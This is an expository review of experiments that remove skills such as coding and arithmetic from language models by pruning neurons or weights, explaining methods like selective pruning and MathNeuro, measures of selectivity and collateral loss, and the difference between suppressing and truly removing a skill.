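# Experiments that remove whole skills, such as coding or arithmetic, from language models

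## What it means to remove a skill, and how removal is measured

A language model is a neural network trained on a very large collection of documents to predict text one small piece at a time. Training also gives it abilities that nobody programmed into it, such as translating, adding numbers and writing Python. Researchers have tried to remove single abilities from trained models while leaving the rest intact. Some want to learn how the network represents abilities. Others are concerned with safety, because a model that cannot help build a cyberweapon is safer to release than one that can but usually refuses.

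Most of these experiments remove harmless skills. Pochinkov and Schoots (2024), in *Dissecting Language Models*, chose coding because it is common and powerful, has excellent datasets and carries little research risk, and they expected their method to carry over to skills such as manipulation. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, removed multiplication and division from one small model and Korean from another before trying to remove knowledge about weapons. Such stand-ins are attractive because anyone can score them, for example by checking whether an arithmetic answer is right or a program passes its tests. They are probably also easier to remove than harmful skills. Pochinkov and Schoots concede that their method needs a dataset that neatly captures the skill, and that many unwanted skills have no such dataset.

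### Skills and facts

A skill is an ability to carry out a kind of task on new inputs. Multiplication is one example. Few training documents contain the product of 47 and 83, so a model asked for it can't rely much on recall and has to apply a procedure to two numbers that may never have appeared together in its training data. The capital of France, by contrast, is a fact that a model can recall because its training documents state it outright many times.

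Language models seem to draw on different kinds of training documents when they recall facts and when they calculate. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024) estimated how strongly each of 5 million training documents had influenced two models' answers to 40 factual questions and 40 simple mathematical ones. The models came from the company Cohere and had 7 billion and 35 billion weights (the numbers that training adjusts). The answer to a factual question appeared among the 500 most influential documents for 55% of questions with the smaller model and 30% with the larger. The answers to the mathematical questions almost never appeared there, even when they existed elsewhere in the sample. The influential documents for those questions tended to demonstrate the procedure in formulae or code, and a document that helped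 with one slope calculation usually helped with others. The influence scores are approximations and the mathematics was easy, so this is decent evidence about calculation and weaker evidence about programming.

A model can also state a rule correctly but fail to apply it. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) reports that OpenAI's GPT-3 could list the correct order of arithmetic operations but gave 3 instead of 4 for (1 + 1) × 2.

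A skill is hard to remove because no single sentence or small set of documents contains it, so there is nothing obvious to delete. Removal is also hard to test, because a model that fails on the problems used to remove the skill may still solve new ones.

### Where a skill could sit in the network

The models in question are nearly all transformers, which consist of a stack of similar layers. Text enters as tokens (words or fragments of words). Each token has a vector, a list of numbers, and every layer adds something to it. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, divide the layer into two parts. The attention heads move information from earlier tokens to the current one; in 47 × 83 they are what can bring the 47 to the place where the answer begins. The feed-forward part then works on each token's vector separately,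 using thousands of hidden units, or neurons. Neuron *u* compares the vector *x* with a stored pattern and produces one number, its activation:

*n*ᵤ = *g*(*x* · *w*ᵢₙ,ᵤ)

Here *g* is a fixed nonlinear function. The layer multiplies each activation by that neuron's output pattern and adds up the results:

Σᵤ *n*ᵤ *w*ₒᵤₜ,ᵤ

The numbers inside the two patterns are weights, and attention heads have weights of their own.

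Disabling a neuron sets *n*ᵤ to zero, which removes one term from the sum and leaves the others in that layer unchanged. Ablation means disabling a component in this way to see what the model can no longer do. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) describes zero ablation, which sets the component's output to zero, and mean ablation, which replaces it with the component's average output over a dataset. Researchers use the average because an output of exactly zero may never occur in normal operation, so the model's performance may drop because the value is unusual rather than because the component is missing. Ablation need not be permanent. *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a switch on each component's output that can be set to 1 or 0 without changing any weights. In pruning, researchers permanently set chosen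 weights, or all the weights into and out of a chosen neuron, to zero.

An ablation that changes nothing is hard to interpret, because the skill may still depend partly on the disabled component. Kadem and Zheng point out that if two heads do the same job, disabling either one has little effect, but disabling both has a large one. Later parts of the network can also compensate for a missing head.

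### What "removed" can mean

Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it loses a chosen skill or piece of knowledge but keeps the rest. Researchers define the task with two sets of examples, a forget set for what the model should lose and a retain set for what it should keep. When Pochinkov and Schoots removed coding, their forget set was program code from GitHub and their retain set was general text with most of the code filtered out. The sets illustrate behaviour and, as Lee and colleagues note, need not be actual portions of the training data.

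If a model writes no working code after such a procedure, only its output may have changed. It might answer every programming request with an apology while its weights may still support coding as well as before. Researchers call this suppression. *Hidden not Deleted* (2026) studies a simplified case, in which training stops a model from reporting one attribute of its input while it still reports others, and examines whether a small change can restore the detection. The paper counts the detection as recovered only if the revived detector can distinguish inputs that have the attribute from inputs that don't, so a larger output is not enough. Similarly, a model that starts producing code-like text again has recovered little unless the code runs.

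There is also a theoretical reason to doubt that a skill missing from a model's output has been removed. According to the analysis in *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026), the output depends on the decoder, the part of the model that turns internal activity into words, while the information that remains in that activity depends on the layers before it. Changing the decoder can therefore suppress an answer without erasing anything from the earlier layers.

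A stronger claim is that the weights no longer support the skill, so neither a better prompt nor a little retraining brings it back. Nobody can test every prompt and every kind of retraining, so the evidence is always a failed attempt to recover the skill, and more thorough attempts give stronger evidence. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) also describes a level between suppression and full removal, at which the model's internal activity still represents the target, but more weakly.

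The strictest standard is a comparison with a model that never learned the skill. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, a paper on the overuse of the word "unlearning", want to reserve the term "machine unlearning" for a version of this standard. Let *D* be the training data, *F* the forget set, and *R* what is left of *D* without *F*. Training involves chance, so training on *R* could produce a whole range of models, with a probability distribution 𝓛(Θ_R). The unlearning procedure has its own distribution of possible results, 𝓛(Θ′). Unlearning succeeds, to within a tolerance τ, if

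Dist(𝓛(Θ′), 𝓛(Θ_R)) ≤ τ

where Dist is a stated measure of the distance between the two, in weights or in behaviour. Exact unlearning requires the distributions to be identical. For most other things that papers call unlearning, Yoon and colleagues propose plainer names, among them suppression, obfuscation, editing and refusal.

In one of their cases, a developer trains a model, without permission, on mathematical solutions generated by another company's model, and later has to make it unlearn them. If the test uses only questions from that dataset, a model can pass by refusing to answer them, even if it still solves other problems better than it would have without the data. Measuring how much of the ability came from the data requires a comparison with a model trained without it. Under the same definition, if the retrained model is still good at mathematics because of the remaining documents,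 correct unlearning should preserve that level of ability. Deleting data is therefore different from deleting a skill, and anyone who wants a model that cannot multiply at all would have to put every document that teaches multiplication into *F*.

Retraining a large model for comparison is often too expensive, and the original data may not be available. Yoon and colleagues answer that researchers can name the best substitute they have, or else claim less. This seems right as a point about honest labelling, but it excludes much of the work on skills from the term "unlearning". Pochinkov and Schoots, for example, explicitly use the term to mean removing ability on a dataset that exemplifies a skill or behaviour. Matching the behaviour of a never-trained model isn't conclusive evidence of removal either, because Lee and colleagues produced models that did so and still relearned the skill unusually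 fast.

### The usual tests

These experiments often use three benchmarks. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) introduced GSM8K, a set of 8,500 school math word problems that each take two to eight steps to solve. *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models* (Austin, Odena and colleagues, 2021) introduced MBPP, a set of 974 short Python tasks for beginners, each with three test cases. MMLU, by Hendrycks and colleagues, has four-option questions in 57 subjects and is usually used to measure general knowledge.

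Tests of mathematics, coding and general knowledge (MMLU) overlap. Austin and colleagues tagged 100 of their programming tasks and found that 58 were mathematical, and MMLU's subjects include mathematics and computer science. Even removing mathematics and nothing else should therefore lower the coding score somewhat and the MMLU score a little.

Some of these tests are now too easy for the best models. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), a curve fitted to top MMLU scores levels off at about 94%, and *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) lists GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 among the models with no reported MMLU score. Most removal experiments use much smaller models, whose scores can still rise or fall.

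### Selectivity, collateral loss and speed of return

A removal experiment can be judged by how much the target skill declined compared with everything else (selectivity), what the model lost that it should have kept (collateral loss), and how quickly the skill returns with retraining.

Take an invented case. A researcher prunes some neurons, after which accuracy on code falls from 60% to 12% and accuracy on ordinary text falls from 50% to 45%. The relative drop is the loss divided by the starting score:

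- code: (60 − 12) / 60 = 80%
- text: (50 − 45) / 50 = 10%

Li, Sun and Weng (2025), in *Effective Skill Unlearning through Intervention and Abstention*, report both the drop in the target skill's score and the drop in other scores. On most of the tasks they tried, the better of their two methods lowered the target skill's score by more than 80% and scores on other skills and MMLU by less than 10%.

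If guessing alone scores 10% on both tests, only the points above 10 reflect ability. Code has then dropped from 50 points to 2, a loss of 96%, and text from 40 to 35, a loss of 12.5%. The coding skill is nearly gone, whereas by the uncorrected scores a fifth of it remained, and the damage to text is somewhat greater than it was by those scores.

The correction for chance is larger on MMLU, because guessing among four options scores 25%. A fall from 50% to 45% removes a fifth of the model's score above chance. When Pochinkov and Schoots pruned Meta's Llama 2 7B to make it less toxic, its MMLU score fell from 33.6% to 33.0%, a relative drop of under 2% uncorrected but 7% above chance. Guessing scores close to zero on GSM8K and MBPP, where the model has to write out an answer. So when a method is meant to remove a skill measured by GSM8K or MBPP and keep the abilities measured by MMLU, uncorrected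 relative drops make it look more selective than it is.

In the original example, pruning the code neurons lowered the code score by 80% and the text score by 10%. If pruning an equal number of neurons at random also lowers the text score by 10%, the collateral loss is still 10%, but the code neurons evidently matter no more to text than neurons in general do. If random pruning leaves the text score unchanged, the same 10% loss suggests that the code neurons contribute to performance on text. The researcher should also measure how random pruning affects the code score. If random pruning lowered it by 70%, the 80% drop would be weak evidence that the researcher had found the right neurons.

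As a sanity check in *Math Neurosurgery*, Christ, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) compared pruning the weights they had identified as specific to mathematics with pruning the same number of random weights. Both hurt reading comprehension and MMLU about equally. *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* draws the random components for its control from outside the 20 highest-ranked, so that the control doesn't disable the parts under study.

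Random pruning also guards against mistaking slight general damage for the loss of a skill. Cobbe and colleagues observed that a written solution quickly becomes unrecoverable once it goes off course. If an answer needs 50 correct tokens in a row, each independent of the others, a model with 99% accuracy per token gets the whole answer right about 60% of the time, and one with 97% accuracy only about 22% of the time. A slight general deterioration would then look like the loss of most of a mathematical skill, while scores on MMLU, where each answer is a single letter, hardly changed. Pochinkov and Schoots avoid this problem by scoring how often the model predicts the next token correctly, but their scores measure how well it predicts code, which doesn't show whether it can write a working program.

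Published figures also tend to reflect a method's best results. Li and colleagues ran each experiment three times and reported the best result. Christ and colleagues tried eight thresholds for choosing weights, from the top 0.01% to the top 15%, and reported whichever worked best. This is a fair way to show what a method can do, but someone applying it once should expect slightly worse results.

To measure how quickly a removed skill returns, researchers use a relearning test, in which they fine-tune the altered model (train it further) on examples of the skill and record how quickly its score recovers. The speed of recovery means little by itself, since a model that never had the skill would also learn it from those examples. Yoon and colleagues therefore call for comparing the altered model's recovery with that of a model retrained without the skill. If the altered model recovers sooner,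 it still had some of the skill. Pochinkov and Schoots suspected that pruning removes a behaviour more thoroughly than other ways of controlling a model, but they left the retraining test to later work because of its cost.

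## Pruning the neurons that respond most to computer code

Pochinkov and Schoots removed coding with a method they call selective pruning. It is based on the guess that if a neuron is active when a model processes code and inactive when it processes other text, the model probably uses it for code. Their 2024 paper was the first broad test of removing coding, and it covered four families of language models released between 2019 and 2023. Meta's OPT and Galactica and the research group EleutherAI's Pythia predict the next token, while the older RoBERTa fills in masked words. The largest model had just under 7 billion weights.

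### How the method chooses neurons

The first step is to run the model on a sample of code and a sample of other text and record every neuron's activation at each token. Most neurons have activations at or near zero most of the time. Pochinkov and Schoots therefore treat zero as a default that carries no information, and they measure a neuron's importance to a dataset by how far its activation departs from zero. They tried four measures. If *z*(*d*) is the activation at token *d*, *N* is the number of tokens and *z̄* is the average activation, the measures are:

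- frequency: the share of tokens with *z*(*d*) > 0
- mean absolute activation: (1/*N*) Σ |*z*(*d*)|
- root mean square: √[(1/*N*) Σ *z*(*d*)²]
- standard deviation: √[(1/*N*) Σ (*z*(*d*) − *z̄*)²]

These measures can rank the same neurons differently. Suppose one neuron has an activation of 1 on every fifth token and 0 otherwise, while another has an activation of 0.2 on every token. Both have a mean absolute activation of 0.2. The steady neuron is five times as important by frequency (1 against 0.2), but it has no importance by standard deviation (0 against 0.4), because an output that never changes carries no information about the input. The main experiments use mean absolute activation because it gave the most reliable results across models.

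The score of a neuron is its importance on the forget set divided by its importance on the retain set:

score = importance(code) / (importance(other text) + ε)

where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Take two invented neurons, A with a mean absolute activation of 0.30 on code and 0.02 on text, and B with 0.40 on code and 0.38 on text. Ignoring ε, their scores are:

- A: 0.30 / 0.02 = 15
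- B: 0.40 / 0.38 ≈ 1.05

Neuron B responds more strongly to code than neuron A does, but it responds almost as strongly to everything else, so the method prunes A early and B much later.

Because the score is a ratio, a neuron with activations of 0.003 on code and 0.0001 on text would score 30 and be pruned before A, although removing it would probably change very little. The score also leaves out the neuron's output weights, which determine how much a given activation affects the rest of the network.

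After ranking the neurons, Pochinkov and Schoots prune the top 2% in the feed-forward layers. They then run the pruned model on the data again, recompute all the scores and prune another 2%. After 50 rounds, no feed-forward neurons remain. Recomputing is meant to catch neurons that compensate for the pruned ones. But when they pruned OPT-1.3B (which has 1.3 billion weights) using only the original scores, the results were slightly better at first, though by little more than chance could explain. In the late stages, however, accuracy on code oddly rose again as they removed more neurons.

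### What the largest OPT model lost

In OPT-6.7B, pruning cut next-token accuracy by about 80% on code and about 20% on general text from the Pile, a large mixed collection. Lighter pruning cut it by about 35% on code and 5% on text. Going from the lighter to the heavier pruning therefore added 45 points of loss on code and 15 on text. The text loss per point of code loss was more than twice as high in this second stage, as one would expect if the method removes the most specialised neurons first.

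The gap is wider when measured by perplexity. By the time code perplexity had risen 64-fold, text perplexity had doubled. The smaller OPT-1.3B started with a perplexity of roughly 12 on general text, which means it was on average as uncertain as if it had to pick among 12 equally likely tokens. Doubling that is serious damage for a model that is supposed to keep its other abilities.

Pochinkov and Schoots rescored the models without the 50 most common tokens to check whether pruning had only removed the ability to predict code's layout. Code is full of easy tokens such as spaces, line breaks and brackets, and before pruning, OPT-1.3B predicted 70% of code tokens correctly but only 51% of text tokens. The method looked slightly more selective without the common tokens, so the loss wasn't confined to punctuation.

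These scores measure how well the model predicts tokens, not whether it can write working programs. A model that has lost 80% of its accuracy on code can hardly write a program that runs, and it may have lost that ability much earlier, perhaps by the time it had lost 35%. But a model that has lost only 5% of its accuracy on text could also have lost much more of its ability to do long calculations. The true loss of other abilities for a given loss of coding ability could therefore be larger or smaller than the published scores suggest.

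Pochinkov and Schoots leave open whether pruning removes knowledge of programming principles or only the ability to handle prompts in the usual format of code. They also did not test whether the model could relearn the skill, which might return quickly with a little retraining.

### Attention neurons and the dropout hypothesis

Pochinkov and Schoots also scored neurons in attention heads. Each head gathers information from earlier tokens into a short vector, and they count each number in that vector as one attention neuron. They applied the same measures except frequency, leaving three, because frequency isn't useful for numbers that don't pass through a function that turns negative values into zeros.

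To compare the two kinds of neuron, the researchers measured how much further accuracy fell on code than on text, and took the largest gap reached during pruning. A larger gap means the pruning was more selective.

| Model | Feed-forward neurons | Attention neurons |
|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 59.6 | 28.4 |
| Galactica-1.3B | 52.4 | 41.7 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 46.2 | 46.6 |
| RoBERTa-355M | 58.3 | 41.5 |

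Feed-forward pruning was clearly more selective in three of the four models. For Pythia, the difference is too small to matter, and the paper is inconsistent about which method leads. Its text describes feed-forward pruning as marginally more effective, but these figures put attention pruning ahead by 0.4 points. The text may be based on an appendix where feed-forward pruning leads by 38.7 to 37.4, using a different accuracy measure and only 20 rounds of pruning.

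Pruning whole attention heads was much less selective, with gaps of only 15 to 19 points for the three models tested in the appendix. A plausible reason is that code and prose rely on the same heads for tasks such as fetching an earlier word, so removing a head damages both.

Pochinkov and Schoots suggest that Pythia's feed-forward neurons separated less well than the other models' because Pythia was trained without dropout, a technique that sets a random share of activations to zero at each training step so that the network can't depend too much on any one of them. OPT, Galactica and RoBERTa all had a dropout rate of 10%. This surprised the researchers, who had expected dropout to spread each skill over more neurons, making skills harder to separate. They now think it makes individual neurons more specialised, and they cite an earlier finding that dropout reduces superposition, the sharing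 of one set of neurons among many unrelated features. If they are right, developers could make skills easier to remove by adding dropout to the attention neurons during training.

The evidence for this is thin because it comes from four model families that also differ in other ways. Their training data differ, and OPT uses a different activation function from the other three. A proper test would train the same model twice, once with dropout and once without, and prune both. Other explanations are also possible. *Decodable But Not Detachable* (2026), for example, argues that whether a subject area acquires its own feed-forward neurons depends on the granularity of the training data.

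### Removing Python and keeping other code

Code may be fairly easy to separate from English prose because the two look so different. Pochinkov and Schoots also tried to remove Python while keeping code in general, and found the two harder to separate. This was partly because their retain set, a mixture of programming languages from GitHub, included Python, so even a perfect removal of Python would have lowered the retain score a little.

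Preliminary experiments with an earlier version of the method, on OPT and Galactica, suggest that model size matters a great deal. Each run was summarised by the area under a curve plotting accuracy on one dataset against accuracy on the other as pruning went on. An area of 1 means both accuracies fell together, while 0 or 2 means one vanished before the other began to fall. The separability score is 100 × |1 − area|, so an area of 1.3 gives 30%.

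| Pair of skills | Smaller models | Larger models |
|---|---|---|
| Code and general text | about 45–65% | about 65–75% |
| Python and code in general | about 0–20% | about 20–35% |

In the smallest models, targeted pruning of Python had almost the same effect as random pruning. The scores are rough, because they don't subtract the effect of random pruning and the general text in those early runs still contained some code. But the trend with size was clear enough to suggest that even larger models might have parts specialized for a single programming language.

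Two later studies looked for such parts. In *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models*, Kargaran, Liu and colleagues (2025) examined Meta's CodeLlama 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. They measured how often each feed-forward neuron was active on each of 11 programming languages and on English, and rescaled each neuron's frequencies to add up to 1. They then computed the entropy, −Σ *p* log *p*, which is low if the neuron is active mainly on one or two languages. This selection method, known as LAPE, came from research on human languages.

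In Llama 3.1, disabling the low-entropy neurons for a language usually raised perplexity more on that language than on others. This worked poorly for Java and C#, whose internal representations closely resemble those of several other languages. In CodeLlama, it hardly worked for any programming language, and when Kargaran and colleagues disabled more than 12,500 neurons, perplexity sometimes rose more on other languages than on the target. They suspect that CodeLlama's additional training, mostly on code, led it to share neurons heavily among programming languages, which would make any one language harder to remove.

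Perplexity again did not reliably indicate programming ability. *Neuron-Guided Interpretation of Code LLMs* (Yin, Gu and Shen, 2025) also applied LAPE to Llama 3.1 8B, but tested whether the model could still write programs that passed their tests, allowing three attempts per problem. Disabling the supposed Python neurons cut the Python score by only 7.7% but the JavaScript score by 36.4%. Disabling the supposed Java neurons raised the Java score slightly. The two studies used different sets of languages and thresholds, which may explain some of the disagreement.

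Yin and colleagues got better results with a score that also accounts for a neuron's effect. They multiplied the size of the activation by the size of the gradient, which estimates how much the model's prediction error would change if the activation changed slightly. A neuron counts as specific to a language if its score on that language is at least 1.5 times its score on any other. They searched for these neurons in both the attention and the feed-forward parts of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, a larger programming model from Alibaba. As a control, they disabled an equal number of random neurons. The table shows some of the changes in the share of problems solved.

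| Neurons disabled | Model | Target language | Worst-hit other language | Target language, random control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go | Llama | −87.7% | C++, −19.2% | −5.3% |
| Go | Qwen | −94.0% | Java, −13.5% | −18.7% |
| C++ | Llama | −85.9% | Java, −35.8% | −34.6% |
| C++ | Qwen | −49.2% | Java, −23.8% | −7.7% |
| Python | Llama | −82.9% | JavaScript, −77.6% | −18.4% |
| Python | Qwen | −42.9% | Java, −20.9% | −28.6% |

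Go is the clearest example of a removable language in this work. Disabling 315 of Llama's neurons, or 0.023% of the total, cut its Go score from 34.8% to 4.3% and left its Java score unchanged. The evidence for Python is much weaker. Llama's Python neurons were nearly as important to JavaScript, so disabling them removed something the two languages share. In Qwen, pruning the Python neurons reduced the JavaScript score by only 1.2%, but it lowered the Python score just 14 points more than random pruning did. The targeting still had some benefit in Qwen, since random pruning hurt three of the other four languages much more.

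Small changes in these scores may well be noise, since some of the random controls raised a score, in one case by 8.6%. But disabling a random 0.9% of Llama's neurons cut the scores in all five languages by between 54% and 77%. The ability to write a correct program is evidently fragile, and many prunings that barely lower next-token accuracy might already have destroyed it.

The opposite experiment keeps one programming language and prunes the weights that matter least for it. In *Deriving Coding-Specific Sub-Models from LLMs using Resource-Efficient Pruning*, Puccioni, Farshin and colleagues (2025) removed half the weights of CodeLlama 13B. For Java, they multiplied the size of each weight by the typical size of its input on 128 Java samples, then set the weights with the smallest products in each layer to zero. They did the same for Python, C++ and JavaScript and tested each pruned model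 on all four languages, allowing ten attempts per problem.

Each pruned model scored highest in the language it was pruned for. Puccioni and colleagues describe this as strong specificity, but the advantage looks mild. The model pruned for Java solved 60.1% of the Java problems, while the other three solved between 54.2% and 55.7%. On JavaScript, the model pruned for JavaScript scored 60.2% and the one pruned for Python scored 59.3%. Every model could still program in all four languages after losing half its weights, so most of what the models kept was probably common to all four.

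### When the retain set is mathematics

In 2025, Li and colleagues used selective pruning as a baseline for two methods of their own, which act while the model runs. They tested it on four newer models, from Gemma 2B to Llama 3 70B, using the MBPP programming tasks for coding and the GSM8K word problems for mathematics. Selective pruning worked when the goal was to remove mathematics and keep coding, but the reverse made the models produce nonsense, even when it removed only 0.01% of the neurons. In Llama 3 8B, that is fewer than 50 of about 460,000 feed-forward neurons.

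Li and colleagues think the likely reason is that coding and mathematics share neurons. The two neurons they examined closely in Gemma 2B were highly active on programming keywords and also responded to numbers. Puccioni and colleagues found similar overlap on a larger scale. Models they pruned to keep code retained slightly more mathematical ability than models pruned for unrelated tasks, and models pruned to keep mathematics retained slightly more coding ability. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026), which covers 46 tasks and six models, reports that disabling the neurons most selective for one task harms other tasks in the same domain more than tasks in different domains. A retain set that resembles the target skill should therefore be a harder test than general text.

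Shared neurons alone don't explain such a sudden collapse, however. A neuron that is equally active on code and mathematics scores about 1, so the method prunes it late. If the two skills shared most of their neurons, the method should become gradually less selective as it ran out of specialised ones, and the model shouldn't collapse within the first 50 neurons.

A better clue comes from Pochinkov and Schoots, who were pruning Llama 2 7B to make it less toxic. They found that a second round, which removed another 0.5% of the feed-forward neurons and 0.5% of the attention neurons, could destroy the model. MMLU accuracy fell to 0% and perplexity rose above 100,000. This didn't happen when they pruned only attention neurons. They suspect the method removed a few "critical neurons" with very large activations, which affect how the next layers rescale their inputs.

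Pruning neurons with the highest ratio of code activation to mathematics activation can remove neurons that are critical to both skills. Suppose a critical neuron has a mean activation of 50 on code and 10 on mathematics problems. Its score is 5, so it is pruned before an ordinary neuron with activations of 0.30 and 0.10, which scores 3, even though the model relies on the critical neuron far more than the ordinary one for mathematics. When the task is to forget mathematics and keep code, the critical neuron scores 10/50, or 0.2, and is kept. This would explain why the method failed in only one direction, but it is a guess until someone checks which neurons the method removed.

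The retain set matters so much because it is the method's only information about what the model should keep. Suppose a hypothetical neuron has an activation of 0.30 on code, 0.02 on school mathematics problems and 0.28 on contracts. With mathematics as the retain set, it scores 15, and the method prunes it as a coding neuron. With a broad mixture of text that includes many contracts, it might score close to 1 and be kept. Using GSM8K alone as the retain set therefore leaves most of the model's other abilities unprotected.

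The toxicity experiment fits this explanation, since its retain set was also narrow, consisting of polite comments from the same collection as the toxic ones. But both collapses also occurred in newer models than OPT or Pythia, so the models' design could be the cause instead. Running selective pruning on Llama 3 with the Pile as the retain set would help to distinguish the two explanations. Yin and colleagues' results show that the number of neurons disabled isn't decisive. Llama 3.1 8B kept most of its programming ability when they disabled 4,656 random neurons, but lost all of it when they disabled the 12,087 neurons important to all five programming languages.

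Coding ability can be removed without removing mathematical ability, although selective pruning failed to do this. Li and colleagues did it with their own methods, and *Reveal and Release* (2025) did it by fine-tuning, which reduced the score on a stricter version of MBPP to zero while preserving mathematics about as well as the best competing method.

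## Pruning the individual weights that matter for mathematics

Selective pruning removes whole neurons. MathNeuro, a method that Christ and colleagues first posted in October 2024 and revised in 2025, instead sets individual weights to zero and leaves the rest of each neuron in place. It removed nearly all of five small models' ability to solve school word problems. How much their other abilities suffered depends on the threshold for choosing weights and on the baseline used for comparison.

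### How MathNeuro chooses weights

MathNeuro takes its measure of importance from Wanda, a method that Mingjie Sun and colleagues designed in 2023 to shrink models. A weight *W*ᵢⱼ connects input *j* to neuron *i*. Its Wanda score is

*S*ᵢⱼ = |*W*ᵢⱼ| · ‖*X*ⱼ‖₂

where ‖*X*ⱼ‖₂ is the norm of the input, meaning the square root of the sum of its squared values over all the tokens in a text. A small weight can matter a great deal if its input is usually large, and a large weight hardly matters if its input stays close to zero. Wanda prunes the weights with the lowest scores, much as Puccioni and colleagues did when they kept Java and discarded half of CodeLlama. MathNeuro prunes from the other end of the ranking.

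Christ and colleagues add up each weight's scores over a sample of mathematics problems, and do the same for a sample of ordinary text. In each layer they take the top *K*% of weights for mathematics, then discard any that are also in the top *K*% for ordinary text:

*T* = Top*K*(mathematics) \ Top*K*(other text)

In an invented example, a matrix of six weights connects three inputs to two neurons, A and B. The norms of the three inputs are 10, 3 and 4 on mathematics problems and 3, 6 and 4 on reading passages.

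| Weight | Value | Mathematics score | Reading score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.9 | 9.0 | 2.7 |
| A2 | −0.2 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| A3 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| B1 | −0.8 | 8.0 | 2.4 |
| B2 | 0.7 | 2.1 | 4.2 |
| B3 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

If *K* is a third, the top two weights are A1 and B1 for mathematics and B2 and A1 for reading. A1 is on both lists, so the method prunes only B1. Without the subtraction, it would also prune A1, the second most important weight for reading.

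The method keeps A1 even though it has the highest mathematics score in the matrix. B1's reading score is almost as high as A1's (2.4 against 2.7), but it falls just below the cutoff, so the method treats B1 as irrelevant to reading. Cases like B1 are probably common, because the size of a weight enters both scores. The ratio between a weight's two scores depends only on its input and is 10/3 for both A1 and B1, so the method prunes B1 and keeps A1 only because of their sizes.

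### What the pruned models lost

The five models were Microsoft's Phi 1.5, Google's Gemma 2 2B and three of Meta's Llama 3 models, ranging from 1 to 8 billion weights. All except Phi had extra training in following instructions. To choose the weights, Christ and colleagues used 500 GSM8K problems and 500 samples from either MMLU or RACE, a reading comprehension exam with four answer choices per question. They repeated the selection five times with different samples and tested every pruned model on the same 200 GSM8K problems, with eight worked examples in the prompt.

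Mathematics scores fell nearly to zero in all five models. In Llama 3.2 1B, this required pruning 1.51% of the weights with MMLU as the ordinary text and 1.84% with RACE. The results were similar when the researchers replaced GSM8K with MATH, a set of harder competition problems.

The subtraction is essential, because when Christ and colleagues pruned all the top weights for mathematics, the models lost reading and general knowledge as well. In Llama 3.2 1B, more than four-fifths of the top 15% of weights for mathematics were also in the top 15% for reading. *On the creation of narrow AI* (2025) warns more generally that a skill may have no components of its own, in which case pruning can't cleanly separate wanted skills from unwanted ones. LAPE, a method for finding neurons specific to one language, gave inconsistent results when Christ and colleagues applied it to mathematics.

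MathNeuro removed mathematical ability even with a single mathematics problem and a single sample of ordinary text, though this harmed performance on other tasks more than larger samples did. With 100 or more samples, two independent draws led it to select sets of weights that overlapped by about 95%.

In a later replication, *LLM Parameters for Math Across Languages*, Shomali, Victor and colleagues (2026) report exact scores. They ran MathNeuro on two of the same Llama models and on Alibaba's Qwen3 4B, averaging over three runs. They left the heavily quantitative subjects out of MMLU because including them could cause weights that matter for mathematics to be mistaken for general ones. The table shows their English results with *K* at 1%. The last column counts only points above the 25% expected from guessing.

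| Model | Ordinary text | GSM8K score | Score on the ordinary task | Loss above chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | RACE | 34.0% → 1.3% | 37.9% → 37.1% | 6% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | MMLU | 34.0% → 2.5% | 45.8% → 40.2% | 27% |
| Qwen3 4B | RACE | 73.5% → 2.0% | 41.4% → 40.2% | 7% |
| Qwen3 4B | MMLU | 73.5% → 2.5% | 71.0% → 66.2% | 10% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | RACE | 76.5% → 1.5% | 44.8% → 42.7% | 11% |

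Pruning showed good selectivity for such a simple method, at least in the two larger models, but the smallest model lost over a quarter of its measurable general knowledge.

Christ and colleagues found that a threshold *K* of 15% worked best for Llama 3.2 1B, but on the replication's figures a much lower threshold would have been better. With RACE as the ordinary text, raising *K* from 0.5% to 15% increased the relative loss on GSM8K only from 94.7% to 96.5%. Meanwhile, the reading score dropped from 37.1% to 32.7%, which means the loss in above-chance performance rose from 6% to 40%. Even at 0.1%, where the method prunes fewer than one weight in a thousand, the GSM8K score fell by 81.5%.

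### "No worse than random pruning"

Christ and colleagues conclude that MathNeuro isolates mathematics, because pruning the weights it selects hurts reading and general knowledge about as much as pruning random weights, which itself does some harm.

The comparison with random pruning is weaker evidence than it appears. With *K* at 15% and RACE as the ordinary text, MathNeuro's set cannot contain any of the top 15% of weights for reading, while about 15% of a random set will come from those weights. If the weights that MathNeuro prunes had nothing to do with reading, pruning them should damage reading less than random pruning does. Similar damage suggests that they matter to reading about as much as an average weight, probably because they include weights like B1, which fall just below the cutoff.

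The comparison with random pruning shows that the loss on GSM8K isn't just general damage. Random pruning lowered the scores somewhat, and more as the number of pruned weights grew, but didn't eliminate them.

### Mathematics or step-by-step writing

A model that could no longer carry out a series of steps would fail GSM8K even if its arithmetic were intact, but it would still pass RACE and MMLU, which only require picking an option.

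The sample answers that Christ and colleagues print are consistent with this. In one problem, Betty has half the price of a $100 wallet and receives $15 from her parents and twice as much from her grandparents. Before pruning, Llama 3.2 1B correctly answered that she needs $5 more. After pruning with RACE as the ordinary text, the model attempted no calculation. It restated the price and then repeated, until it ran out of space, that her grandparents had given her $15.

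Pruning often causes loops like these, and they don't by themselves show that a model has lost its mathematical ability. In *Exploring the Limits of Pruning*, Siam, Tausif-Ul-Islam and colleagues (2026) removed the feed-forward neurons *least* specific to mathematics from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model. With 30% of the neurons gone, 99.7% of its answers fell into a loop or failed to stop. It still solved 68.7% of the GSM8K problems, because it often reached the right answer before the loop began.

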